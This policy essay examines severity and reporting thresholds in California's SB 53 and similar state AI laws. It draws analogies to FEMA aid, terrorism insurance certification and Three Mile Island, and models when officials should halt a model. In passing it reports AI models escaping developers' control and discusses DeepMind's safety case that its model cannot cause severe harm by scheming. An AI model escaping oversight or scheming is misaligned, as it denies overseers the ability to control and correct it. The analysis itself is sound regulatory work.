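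A third method, used in finance, deals with harms that never stop. Banks expect some fraud every day, so they compare their losses with a normal level and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England similarly requires firms to decide in advance how much disruption to an important service would be intolerable.

An AI regulator could set a tolerance for minor losses of control. If a developer normally had five a month, and they happened independently, a month with twelve or more would occur by chance only about 0.5% of the time. The regulator could therefore reasonably require an explanation at twelve, even if every incident was harmless. The same method could apply to psychological harm, using a rise in the share of users who show warning signs.

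This method depends on consistent records. Gomez and colleagues propose that developers first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously, and only then set tolerances. If each developer chose its own baseline, a company with many incidents could treat them as normal. Tolerances also suit only harms that are tolerable in small numbers, unlike the theft of model weights, where a single case should prompt action.

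### The costs of a low threshold

A low threshold could produce more reports than officials can read. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the Act was not meant to require a report each time an AI company was involved in a cybersecurity incident. That limit is sensible, since most such incidents are ordinary computer crimes. But even if OpenAI had reported all 80 or so incidents in California's complaint, a small team could have read them. *Trust but Verify* treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main design choices for the state. Developers could send a short notice of every escape, a full report only when officials ask for one, and a monthly total of minor faults.

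Reports of small failures can also reveal trade secrets or weaknesses that an attacker could use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes California's existing confidential portal, where developers and members of the public can report incidents. Lowering the threshold would therefore not require a new system for handling secrets.

Confidentiality has a drawback, because other developers may need the warning too. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to Constantin. They may have been about to do so anyway, but quite possibly one company's disclosure led the others to check their records or made it easier for them to speak. An anonymised annual report would come too late to have that effect. Officials could instead send developers a prompt warning that describes the type of failure without naming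 the company or explaining how to reproduce it.

The hardest problem is that a company can avoid reporting incidents by not looking for them. Gomez and colleagues note that developers hold most of the early evidence and have the least incentive to report it. A company that improves its monitoring will find more escapes, and may look more dangerous than a rival that finds none. California's lawsuit could make developers more reluctant to report, because a company's own records of its failures have become part of the case against it. SB 53 penalises large developers for failing to report an incident, but does not stop the state from using a report against the company that made it.

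A law modelled on the aviation rules could protect AI developers that report promptly, but full protection would go too far. A pilot who strays off course has usually made an honest mistake, whereas a company may have chosen to run a dangerous test with weak safeguards because better ones would have taken longer. If reporting protected it from all consequences, it could keep making that choice. A narrower rule could bar the state from penalising a company based on its report alone. The company would still be liable for harm to other people and for recklessness that investigators established from other evidence.

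Such a rule would remove one reason for companies not to look for incidents, but to make them look, the state would need to require monitoring, as OpenAI proposed in August, and be able to check that they did it. A low incident count could then be evidence of a safe system, which it cannot be when a company decides how closely to watch its own models.

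## How the figure is chosen, updated and avoided

Auditors can compare the figure in a compensation law with what a state, company or insurer can afford to pay. The AI laws' thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion do not measure anyone's ability to pay, so it is much harder to say what would show that they are too high or too low.

### One dollar per person

FEMA's damage indicator started in 1986 at $1 per state resident. OIG (2012), a report by the inspector general of FEMA's parent department, found that FEMA had based the amount on national income per person. State of Oregon's *Public Assistance Initial Damage Assessment Process and Per Capita indicator 2025* (2025) describes the threshold as a reasonable amount of damage for a state to recover from without federal public assistance. According to PolicyRisk, FEMA uses a much higher threshold, $189 per person in 2026 (about $2.4 billion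 for Illinois), when it considers raising the federal share of the costs from 75% to as much as 90%.

Falling below the indicator does not rule out aid. GAO noted in 2001 that federal disaster law forbids FEMA to refuse help "solely by virtue of an arithmetic formula" based on income or population.

FEMA left the indicator at $1 until 1999 and then began raising it with consumer prices, without making up for earlier inflation. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2020), it put the loss of purchasing power over that period at 51%. That seems to be a mistake, because prices rose by about half, so a dollar bought about a third less.

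In 2012, when the indicator was $1.35, GAO calculated that it would have been $2.07 if FEMA had adjusted it for inflation from the start, and $3.57 in 2011 if it had risen with income per person. GAO examined 508 disaster declarations from fiscal years 2004 to 2011 and found that 25% would not have met the inflation-adjusted figure and 44% would not have met the income-adjusted one. Some of the states involved might have received aid anyway, but by FEMA's original reasoning, states could have afforded many of the disasters that the federal government helped to pay for.

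GAO also thought that FEMA was measuring the wrong thing, and suggested using total taxable resources, an estimate of everything in a state's economy that the state could tax. In 2020 FEMA accepted that the indicator did not accurately measure what states could manage, and proposed raising it. FEMA has evidently not done so, because the $2.01 that applies from October 2026 is about what inflation alone would have produced since 2012.

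The invented chemical release had public costs of $40 million, above the current Illinois threshold of about $25.8 million. If FEMA had made up for the missing years, the indicator would be about $3.08 and the threshold about $39.5 million, so the release would barely exceed it. If the indicator had followed incomes, it would be more than $5 and the threshold at least $65 million, so Illinois would be expected to pay for the whole disaster.

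### Ability to pay and the value of prevention

A precaution is worth its cost to society if it costs less than the harm it prevents on average. If it costs *c* a year and lowers the yearly chance of a harm *h* from *p₀* to *p₁*, the condition is

*c < (p₀ − p₁)h*

The cost-benefit test for prevention does not depend on anyone's ability to pay. Suppose a barrier around an Illinois waterworks costs $300,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $20 million flood from 3% to 1%. It saves an average of $400,000 a year, so the state should build it, even though the flood is below FEMA's threshold. A larger barrier costs $2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million flood from 1.5% to 0.5%. It saves an average of only $1 million a year, so the state should not build it, even though the flood is far above the threshold. If Illinois became twice as rich, there would be a good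 case for doubling the threshold, but the state should still build only the first barrier.

The indicator can weaken a state's incentive to prevent damage. If the federal government will pay at least 75% of the repairs after the $100 million flood, the state saves at most a quarter of the repair cost by preventing the damage.

An injurer's limited assets can be a reason for the law to require precautions, but they do not determine which precautions are worth taking. A legislature therefore could not get a good prevention figure by copying a compensation figure, even one that perfectly measured ability to pay.

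### From "mass casualties" to 50 people

The numbers in the AI laws have changed several times in two years.

| Text | Casualty limb | Damage limb |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", no number | At least $500 million |
| New York, June 2025 | At least 100 people | At least $1 billion |
| California SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 people | More than $1 billion |
| California SB 53, September 2025 (enacted) | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |
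| New York and Illinois, 2026 | More than 50 people | More than $1 billion |

*SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the earlier bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, gives no reason for the $500 million figure. The bill relied on the figure less than SB 53 does, because it also covered other grave harms "of comparable severity". A court could have applied that clause to a disaster that fell slightly short of the figure.

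The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave one reason for the later threshold in its July analysis, *SB 53* (2025): with such a high threshold, "only the most dire situations are captured". This supports choosing a high number, but it would justify a threshold of 500 people as well as one of 100.

The July analysis also connects the definition with advice from the working group the governor appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The group had recommended that lawmakers focus on *marginal risk*, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technology such as search engines. This sensible advice concerns how much risk a model adds, rather than how many people are hurt. If a model caused an accident that killed twenty people, and no search engine could have caused it, all twenty deaths would count as marginal risk, but the accident would still fall below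 the threshold.

By September the casualty figure had dropped from 100 to 50. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the main amendments since July in a new analysis but did not mention this one. The omission is only weak evidence that there was no reason for the change, because the list covers amendments that narrowed the bill to satisfy its opponents, and a lower threshold broadens it. Legislators may also have explained the change elsewhere.

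Other amendments to the same definition probably mattered more than the number. The July text covered any cyberattack that a model helped with, so it would have included an attack directed by a human hacker that killed three hundred people. The enacted law does not cover such an attack as a cyberattack. The July text also covered harm from a single "scheme, or course of conduct", not just a single incident. Comparing only the two numbers would make the enacted law look stricter than the July text.

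### Fifty deaths in money

The two limbs can be compared by putting a price on preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation does this when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. Its *value of a statistical life*, $13.7 million for 2024, is based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $137 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of death, they would together pay $13.7 million to prevent one death on average.

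At that value, 51 deaths are equivalent to about $700 million and $1 billion to 73 deaths, so the two limbs are fairly close. They were about as close when the casualty figure was 100, which is equivalent to $1.37 billion, though the damage limb was then easier to meet. This closeness may be a coincidence, since the committee's analyses contain no such calculation. It shows only that the limbs are roughly consistent with each other, and both could still be ten times too high or too low.

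Counting serious injuries equally with deaths changes the comparison considerably. The department values an injury as a fraction of a death, depending on how severe the injury is.

| Harm to 51 people | Fraction of a death | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 100% | $699 million |
| Critical injury | 59.3% | $414 million |
| Serious injury | 10.5% | $73 million |
| Moderate injury | 4.7% | $33 million |

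An incident with 51 serious injuries and no deaths would meet the casualty threshold, though those injuries would be valued at about $73 million, roughly a fourteenth of the damage threshold. It would take about 695 such injuries to equal $1 billion. Because SB 53 doesn't define "serious injury", a court might also count some injuries that the department would call moderate. Both of the committee's summaries could mislead readers because they describe the casualty threshold as a number of deaths and leave out injuries.

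Counting injuries and deaths equally makes more sense as a rule for forecasting than as a judgment about value, which is hard to defend. If the law gave an injury a tenth of the weight of a death, the result would depend on a guess about how many badly hurt people would reach a hospital in time to survive.

### What companies and their reviewers call severe

AI companies have used very different figures in their own policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which Anterola and colleagues still used for comparison in July 2026, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Even if "thousands" means 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the casualty threshold is about 40 times California's and the economic threshold is about 200 times California's. The two thresholds are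 also less consistent with each other than California's are, because 2,000 deaths are equivalent to about $27 billion.

An attack that killed 500 people would be far above California's threshold but below OpenAI's definition. A company that assessed only harms that met OpenAI's definition would not satisfy SB 53. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because a model able to run whole attacks on defended networks would cross OpenAI's capability threshold whether the expected number of deaths was 500 or 5,000.

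Google DeepMind did not define "severe harm" in its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In earlier work, it described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide which harms qualify.

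Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on the safety case and found they could not assess it without defining the harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) therefore defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Unlike SB 53, this sets a much higher threshold for casualties than for deaths. The ratio is at least ten to one, close to the Department of Transportation's ratio for serious injuries.

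The choice of figure affected the review. Google DeepMind had claimed that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, and concluded that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost Britain alone an estimated $2 billion or more. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

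Only the CrowdStrike failure was severe by the reviewers' own definition, because Knight Capital's loss was less than half of $1 billion. Neither failure would be severe under OpenAI's definition, so neither would disprove the claim. The reviewers were right that a developer should define the harm before arguing that its model cannot cause it. Otherwise, it can wait for critics' examples and choose a definition that excludes them.

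### A billion dollars in ten years

Inflation gradually makes a fixed sum of money easier to reach. If prices rise 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys today. A cyberattack that would destroy $800 million of equipment at today's prices falls below SB 53's damage limb. In ten years, replacing the same equipment would cost about $1.075 billion, which would put the same attack above it. Inflation doesn't affect the casualty limb, which is set at more than 50 people.

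The June 2024 text of SB 1047 would have required California to adjust the bill's $500 million threshold each year from 2026 in line with the state's consumer prices, rounded to the nearest $100. That rounding is much too precise for a figure that developers have to compare with a forecast, but the adjustment itself was sensible. At 3% a year, the threshold would have risen to $672 million after ten years. SB 53, from which New York and Illinois took their thresholds, has no such adjustment.

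FEMA raises its per-person indicator with prices but leaves the indicator's $1 million minimum fixed. In 2001, when the indicator was $1.04 per person, the minimum set the threshold for the seven least populous states. The indicator is now $2.01, which puts even Wyoming's threshold at about $1.2 million, so the minimum no longer affects any state.

Inflation makes SB 53 slightly stricter each year. Some people may welcome this, but legislators have not decided that smaller losses deserve more attention, and the effect can become large over time. American presidents have required agencies to analyse the costs and benefits of major regulations since 1981, when a regulation counted as major if it was expected to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year. President Biden raised the threshold to $200 million in 2023, and President Trump restored the old figure in 2025. Prices have more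 than tripled since 1981, so in real terms the threshold is now less than a third of what it was.

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, which contains the severity threshold, so legislators would have to initiate any change to that threshold themselves. The governor's working group had advised lawmakers to provide ways of changing both the values of their thresholds and what the thresholds measure.

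They would also have to decide which index to use. For disaster aid, GAO had a good argument for incomes over prices, because the indicator is supposed to follow what states can afford. In a prevention law, indexing to consumer prices would keep the real size of the damage constant. That is a reasonable aim, but without a recorded reason for choosing $1 billion, nobody can be sure the legislature shared it.

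### Just below the line

In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the law professor Adam Kolber calls a law smooth if a gradual change in the facts leads to a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if a small change in the facts sometimes has a dramatic effect and at other times has none.

Federal disaster aid can jump sharply at the threshold. If Illinois suffers $25 million of public damage, just below its threshold, it may have to pay for all of it. If the damage is $26 million and the President approves aid, the federal government pays at least $19.5 million and the state pays at most $6.5 million. The state could therefore pay $18.5 million less than it would have for $25 million of damage. Covéa's reinsurance had no such jump at its £10 million threshold, because it covered only the part of a loss above that sum.

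SB 53 is bumpy too, because all of a developer's duties for a risk begin at once when the forecast passes 50 deaths. Kolber accepts that bumpy laws can be worth having when they are simpler to run, but they give people near the threshold a strong reason to end up on the less burdensome side.

Many French labour rules begin to apply when a company has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, found that the number of companies falls sharply between 49 employees and 50. Some companies with 49 had presumably decided not to hire a fiftieth person, which is legal, so clustering below a threshold is not in itself evidence of cheating.

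Others may lower the count to stay under the threshold. American health-privacy rules require a hospital to tell the government within 60 days if a breach exposes 500 or more patients' records, and the government puts the breach on a public list. The hospital can report smaller breaches once a year. A hospital with 510 exposed records might bring the count below 500 by deciding that a dozen patients appear twice, or that nobody opened their files. An investigator can check the count against the same records, and would have reason to do so if many hospitals reported 490 to 499 patients.

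Adjusting a forecast to fall below the threshold is easier, and it need not involve a false statement. Suppose a developer is assessing whether its model could disable the computers of twelve hospitals at once, and it expects five deaths at each hospital that cannot switch to manual systems. If it assumes that none can switch, it forecasts 60 deaths, which is above the threshold, but if it assumes that three can, it forecasts 45, which is below. Either assumption could be made in good faith, and the forecast can't be checked against a list of victims unless the attack happens.

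Clustering just below the threshold would not reveal shaded forecasts either. The French study used data on a very large number of companies, but only a few large AI developers publish risk assessments, and SB 53 does not require these to include a forecast death toll. A developer could also assume that more backup systems work and forecast 20 deaths instead of 49, or decide that the attack is not foreseeable and give no number.

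Developers could make shading easier to see by publishing the assumptions that, if changed, would move a risk across the threshold. In the hospital example, the developer would have to disclose that its conclusion depended on at least two of the twelve hospitals coping without computers, and hospital managers could say whether that was realistic.

Duties that increased in steps with the forecast number of deaths would also give developers less reason to forecast low. California could require a short public summary for any listed risk of 10 or more deaths and keep the full set of duties for risks of more than 50. A developer that lowered its forecast from 60 deaths to 45 would still have to disclose the risk and its reasoning for the number. Developers would have to write about more risks, but each summary would take little work.

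## Who decides that the line is crossed, and what a mistake costs

Publishing a forecast's assumptions makes it easier to check, but somebody still has to decide whether the risk is above the threshold. After an event, somebody also has to decide whether the harm crossed the threshold, even when officials can count it. In two American cases, a bombing and a nuclear accident, that decision either took more than a year or was never made.

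### Boston and the $5 million floor

On 15 April 2013 two bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon killed three people and injured more than 260. President Obama called the bombing an act of terror the next day. The Treasury never certified it as one under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act.

According to the U.S. Treasury's text of that Act, the Treasury Secretary must personally decide whether to certify an attack, after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security. The attack must have been violent or dangerous, caused damage in the United States, and been an attempt to coerce the public or the government. The Secretary cannot certify it if property and casualty insurers lost $5 million or less. If they lost more, the Secretary may certify it but does not have to, and no court can review the decision.

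The Boston Marathon bombings probably caused less than the $5 million in insured losses that the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires. Levenson, in *US Treasury Has Not Determined Boston Marathon Bombings Were 'Act of Terrorism'*, reports $1.9 million in claims at the largest property and casualty insurers in Massachusetts. Smaller insurers would have needed another $3.1 million in claims for the total to reach the floor. The Act also excludes health and life insurance, so most of the cost of treating the injured did not count. If a frontier model had contributed to an attack with this many casualties in one of the ways listed in California's SB 53, the harm would probably have exceeded that law's casualty threshold, even though the attack may have been too small for the Treasury to certify as terrorism.

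The Treasury did not give this or any other reason. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that, seventeen months after the bombing, a spokesperson still said the Secretary "has not determined" whether there had been an act of terrorism. In PropertyCasualty360's *Industry wants clarity on what constitutes a terrorist event in TRIA renewal* (2014), insurance brokers had already complained about the silence.

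No federal money depended on the answer, because Boston's losses were far below the trigger for federal payments. The Treasury pays only when insured losses from certified attacks in a year exceed that trigger, which was $100 million in 2013 and is now $200 million. Once they do, it now pays 80% of each insurer's losses beyond a deductible equal to a fifth of the insurer's premiums in the previous year. An insurer with $500 million of premiums and $300 million of losses would bear the first $100 million and receive $160 million of the remaining $200 million.

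Certification would still have affected local businesses. Many commercial policies exclude certified acts of terrorism if the customer has declined terrorism cover, so certifying the bombing could have made those customers lose their claims, as Boston 25 News reported. According to Treasury & Risk's *What is terrorism* (2014), the Massachusetts insurance commissioner, Joseph Murphy, said that businesses and public figures had taken the "unusual" position that no terrorist act had occurred. They wanted to keep insurers from relying on the exclusion. But Levenson writes that the lack of certification was holding up some other payments. The Treasury's silence therefore helped some businesses and hurt others, much as a decision would have.

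Congress responded in 2015 by ordering the Treasury to study the certification process and to issue rules setting a timeline for it. The Treasury's *The Process for Certifying an "Act of Terrorism"* (2015) points out that the Act does not define "losses". Suppose that a month after an attack, insurers have paid $3 million and set aside another $4 million for claims they have received. The attack is below the floor if the Secretary counts only payments, and above it if the Secretary also counts the money set aside. Seven of the nine commenters supported some kind of time limit, with suggestions ranging from under 30 days to 90 days. The Treasury resisted a rigid limit because investigators may need longer to establish why someone carried out an attack.

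### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, lost cooling water and part of its core melted. About 144,000 people left the area. In April 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) determined that the accident was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

An accident has to pass two tests to qualify. One concerns the release. Somebody outside the plant must have faced a possible dose above a set level, such as 20 rem to the whole body (a rem is a unit of radiation dose), or the release must have contaminated land outside the plant to a set degree. The other test concerns the damage, and an accident can pass it in any of these ways:

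- radiation or another hazard of the nuclear material kills five people outside the plant or puts them in hospital within 30 days;
- one person suffers $2.5 million of damage, or everyone together suffers $5 million;
- at least 50 people suffer $5,000 of damage each, and the total is at least $1 million.

The NRC estimated that nobody outside the plant could have received as much as 0.1 rem, a two-hundredth of the whole-body level. The dose estimates were partly guesswork because a radiation monitor at the plant had gone off its scale, but even a hundredfold error would not have changed the result. Because the accident did not meet the release test, it could not count as an extraordinary occurrence, however much damage it caused.

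The Three Mile Island accident may well have passed the damage test, because the rules count the cost of reasonable steps to avoid radiation, which can include leaving home. In 1981 insurers agreed to a $25 million settlement, including $20 million for economic losses.

The NRC's decision made lawsuits harder. After an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, the operator cannot deny fault, and people have three years to sue after discovering their injury and its cause. Because the NRC did not declare one at Three Mile Island, people in the area had to rely on ordinary law. In 1996 a federal appeals court rejected a group of claims that had missed Pennsylvania's two-year deadline, and the longer period might have saved some of them. It would not have helped anyone prove that radiation had made them ill, which was the main obstacle for most of the roughly 2,000 people who sued over their health.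 No court could review the NRC's decision or the Treasury Secretary's.

The NRC's question was easier to answer than the Treasury's, because a radiation dose is easier to establish than a bomber's motive. The NRC still needed a year to decide, even though the accident was over and it had the evidence.

### Who decides under the AI laws

Four kinds of decider appear in the AI laws and in the federal bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026. They answer different questions.

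| Decider | What they decide | When |
|---|---|---|
| Developer, under all three state laws | Whether a risk is foreseeable, material and above the threshold | Before release, and regularly for internal use |
| Independent auditor, under the Illinois law | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the law | Once a year from 2028 |
| State attorney general | Whether to sue a developer for breaking the law | After a suspected violation |
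| Federal judge, under the Anthropic draft | Whether a model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk above the threshold | When the Commerce Department petitions |

At present, the developer alone decides whether a risk is above the severity threshold. The only other party that would decide is the judge, whose role exists only in a draft.

Developers know their models best, but they gain from concluding that a risk is small. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* warns that confirmation bias and conflicting incentives can weaken a company's safety argument about its own model. The external reviewers found several gaps in the published safety case. They could not tell, for example, whether "internal deployment" meant use by a few teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, which greatly affects how much harm a model could do. They could not fill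 such gaps because they had little contact with Google DeepMind during the review.

An Illinois auditor will be in a better position. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer can restrict copying and note-taking to protect its secrets. The auditor must describe any material deviations from the law, examine the developer's internal controls and explain its own methods. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

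But the auditor mainly checks compliance. If a company's framework tells staff to assume that most hospitals can cope without computers, and staff follow it, an auditor could find full compliance even though the forecast is much too low. A good auditor might criticise the assumption anyway. A yearly audit is also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June 2026, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

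The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids payments that depend on the result, but a company that dislikes one year's report could presumably hire a different auditor for the next. Charlie Bullock of LawAI raised this problem about the Anthropic draft, under which evaluators could certify themselves. Hashim quotes his prediction that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The objection is weaker in Illinois, where auditors must have "demonstrated competence" and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Very few candidates may meet these conditions, since Latham & Watkins expects that financial auditors will often lack knowledge of AI safety and AI researchers will often lack audit experience or independence.

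An attorney general is independent of the developer and can force it to hand over documents. However, penalties under the three state laws are at most $1 million for a first violation, and the laws do not let an attorney general block a model for being too risky.

The judge in the Anthropic draft would have that power, but would depend on other people for evidence. An evaluator would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and the department would then make its case in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Hashim reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. This would protect developers from an official who acts on weak evidence or a grudge, but a judge with no training in the subject would have to choose between experts who disagree about whether a new model could cause a catastrophe.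 Mowshowitz adds that the government's only source of information inside a company would probably be an evaluator the company chose.

Oddly, the compensation laws keep courts out of decisions about past events, while the draft would leave a much harder decision about the future entirely to a court. This is probably because the draft would let the government halt a company's business before the company had harmed anyone, and judges normally review such powers. That justifies a court hearing, but the hearing could come after the halt.

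### The missing risk tiers

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times. In May, OpenAI had published the framework that SB 53 requires, in which it said it would assess each new model for four dangers and assign each danger a risk tier from one to three. The dangers were offensive hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI then published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

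OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. It said the May document explained how its practices fitted particular legal requirements.

That answer is fairly good for hacking, because OpenAI had published a rating for Astra, the highest available under the older policy. It is weak for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older policy does not cover. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the Hugging Face break-in only two months earlier. The company may have assigned tiers internally without publishing them, but SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and publish summaries of their assessments.

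The Midas Project made this accusation by comparing OpenAI's promise with the documents it published later. Anyone can repeat that comparison, and it requires no forecast. Outsiders would have found it harder to challenge a published finding that loss of control was unlikely to kill more than fifty people. Even if a court agreed with the group about all three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, at $1 million per violation, unless the court counted more than one violation per release.

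*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report, defends this division of labour. It argues that because companies have most of the expertise, they should design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies should check the companies' claims. It recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", the people and organisations able to do the checking.

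The recommendation is sensible, and it matters more for SB 53 than for the Illinois law because SB 53 requires no audit. Finding enough independent experts will be hard. Since working on the report, one of its writers has moved to Anthropic, another to the state office that receives incident reports, and a member of its advisory group to OpenAI.

### How sure to be before acting

Even with the best checking, whoever decides whether the line is crossed will be uncertain and will sometimes be wrong. How much certainty to require depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

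Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model will cause harm above the threshold unless officials stop it. If they stop a model that would have been harmless, the needless halt costs *C₁*. If they fail to stop a dangerous one, the failure costs *C₂*, which is the loss beyond what a halt would have cost. The expected cost of a mistake is *(1 − p)C₁* if they act and *pC₂* if they do not. They should therefore act when

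*p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)*

If a model earns $8 billion a year, a 45-day halt, the length in the Anthropic draft, costs about $1 billion in revenue. Lost revenue is only a rough measure of the cost to society, because customers may switch to another model or value the service at more than they pay. Suppose that failing to halt the model when a halt is needed costs $20 billion, equivalent to about 1,460 deaths at the US Department of Transportation's value for preventing one. Officials should act when the probability that a halt is needed is above 1/21, or about 5%. A halt at 6% would be correct even though 94% of such halts would turn out to be needless.

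Disaster payments are different because officials can often correct a mistake. If FEMA wrongly pays a state $20 million, it can ask for the money back. If it wrongly refuses, it can pay after an appeal. Suppose correcting either mistake costs about $1 million in delay and paperwork. The formula then gives 50%, which is close to the civil courts' usual "more likely than not" standard.

Correcting a mistake also requires a legal way to challenge it. Neither a business in Boston nor people near Three Mile Island could appeal, the first against the Treasury's silence and the second against the NRC's finding. They can in principle still receive money late, but the two laws make that very unlikely.

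If officials fail to prevent a catastrophe that kills 1,460 people, nobody can undo the deaths. Officials should therefore usually require less certainty to act against a possible catastrophe than to pay compensation after one, as long as the burden of prevention is small compared with the harm.

That condition does not hold for every harm above California's threshold. By the same measure, fifty-one deaths amount to a loss of about $700 million. If a halt costs $1 billion, officials should wait until the probability of that harm reaches about 59%. If a $10 million repair could remove the danger, they should require it at a probability of about 1.4%. These probabilities would be almost the same for forty-nine deaths, because the formula depends on the size of the harm and the cost of the remedy, not on whether deaths exceed fifty.

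The result also depends on how well the halt works. If it would prevent only half of these catastrophes, perhaps because attackers could use a rival's model, the 5% in the first example becomes about 10%.

### The developer's sums and the judge's

The formula gives a different result for a developer that considers only its own losses. Suppose a company worth $50 billion could delay a model that might cause $500 billion of harm, and the delay would cost it $1 billion. For society, the delay is worthwhile if the probability of that harm is above about 0.2%. The company can lose no more than $50 billion, so for its owners the figure is about 2%. Even with a perfect and honest estimate of the risk, it would accept ten times as high a chance of catastrophe. Better forecasting would not remove this difference, which is a strong reason to give someone else at least part of the decision.

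Under the Anthropic draft, the judge would have to consider how a halt would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge who followed the draft literally would weigh *C₁* in the formula, ignore *C₂*, and never stop a model. Judges would probably still take the danger into account, since the Commerce Department has to prove it before they can order anything. But a developer's lawyers could use the one-sided instruction to argue that the danger matters less than the harm of a halt. Adding an instruction to consider the harm of continued use would take one sentence.

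### The cost of needless halts

A serious argument against acting at 5% is that a needless halt can do harm that lasts much longer than 45 days and goes well beyond lost revenue. Hospitals and software companies might be using the model to find weaknesses in their systems, and an attacker could exploit one that they would otherwise have repaired. A government that can stop models on weak evidence can also threaten to do so for other reasons. Anthropic's Anthony Cimino raised this risk of abuse, though he accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used".

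Mowshowitz would stop a model first and argue later, but he writes that the 2026 export controls on Anthropic's Fable model permanently harmed relations with American allies and confidence in American technology. He prefers a formal procedure that a company can quickly challenge in court. If effects like these raised the cost of a needless halt to $5 billion, officials should wait until the probability of the $20 billion catastrophe reached 20%.

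Officials may also overestimate the probability. Suppose a test flags every dangerous model and 10% of safe ones. If one model in 50 is dangerous, a flagged model has about a 17% chance of being dangerous, and stopping it is reasonable at the original costs. If only one in 1,000 is dangerous, the chance is about 1%. Stopping every flagged model would then cause about 100 needless halts for each catastrophe prevented, costing $100 billion to avoid $20 billion of harm. A low standard therefore requires good evidence about how often the test is wrong. Officials could collect it by having evaluators retest blocked models more thoroughly.

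Personal incentives could bias them in the same direction. If an official allows a model that causes a disaster, there will be an inquiry, whereas people who would have benefited from a blocked model may never know what they missed. But an official who stops a popular model faces pressure from a rich company's lawyers and lobbyists, and that pressure may well be stronger.

*Trust but Verify* describes a similar problem for legislators, who may entrench rules that do not work if they act too soon, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. The report proposes collecting more evidence, but that takes time, and the model may be in use meanwhile.

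### A short halt before a long one

Workplace safety law has a partial solution. Cimino compared the halting power in Anthropic's draft to how courts handle urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz replied that under that law, the government can obtain a temporary order without first notifying the employer. The order lasts at most five days, after which the employer can contest it at a hearing.

Halting the $8 billion model for five days would cost about $110 million in revenue. That is worthwhile if the probability of a $20 billion catastrophe is above about 0.5%, compared with 5% for the 45-day halt. This assumes that the danger falls within those five days or that officials can use them to remove it. Otherwise, the short halt is valuable only for what officials learn during it.

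Shorter halts also help when experts disagree about the probability. If their estimates for a model range from 1% to 30%, every estimate justifies the five-day halt, but the lowest does not justify the 45-day halt. Evaluators could use the five days to test the model further, and the judge could then hear from the developer before deciding on the longer halt.
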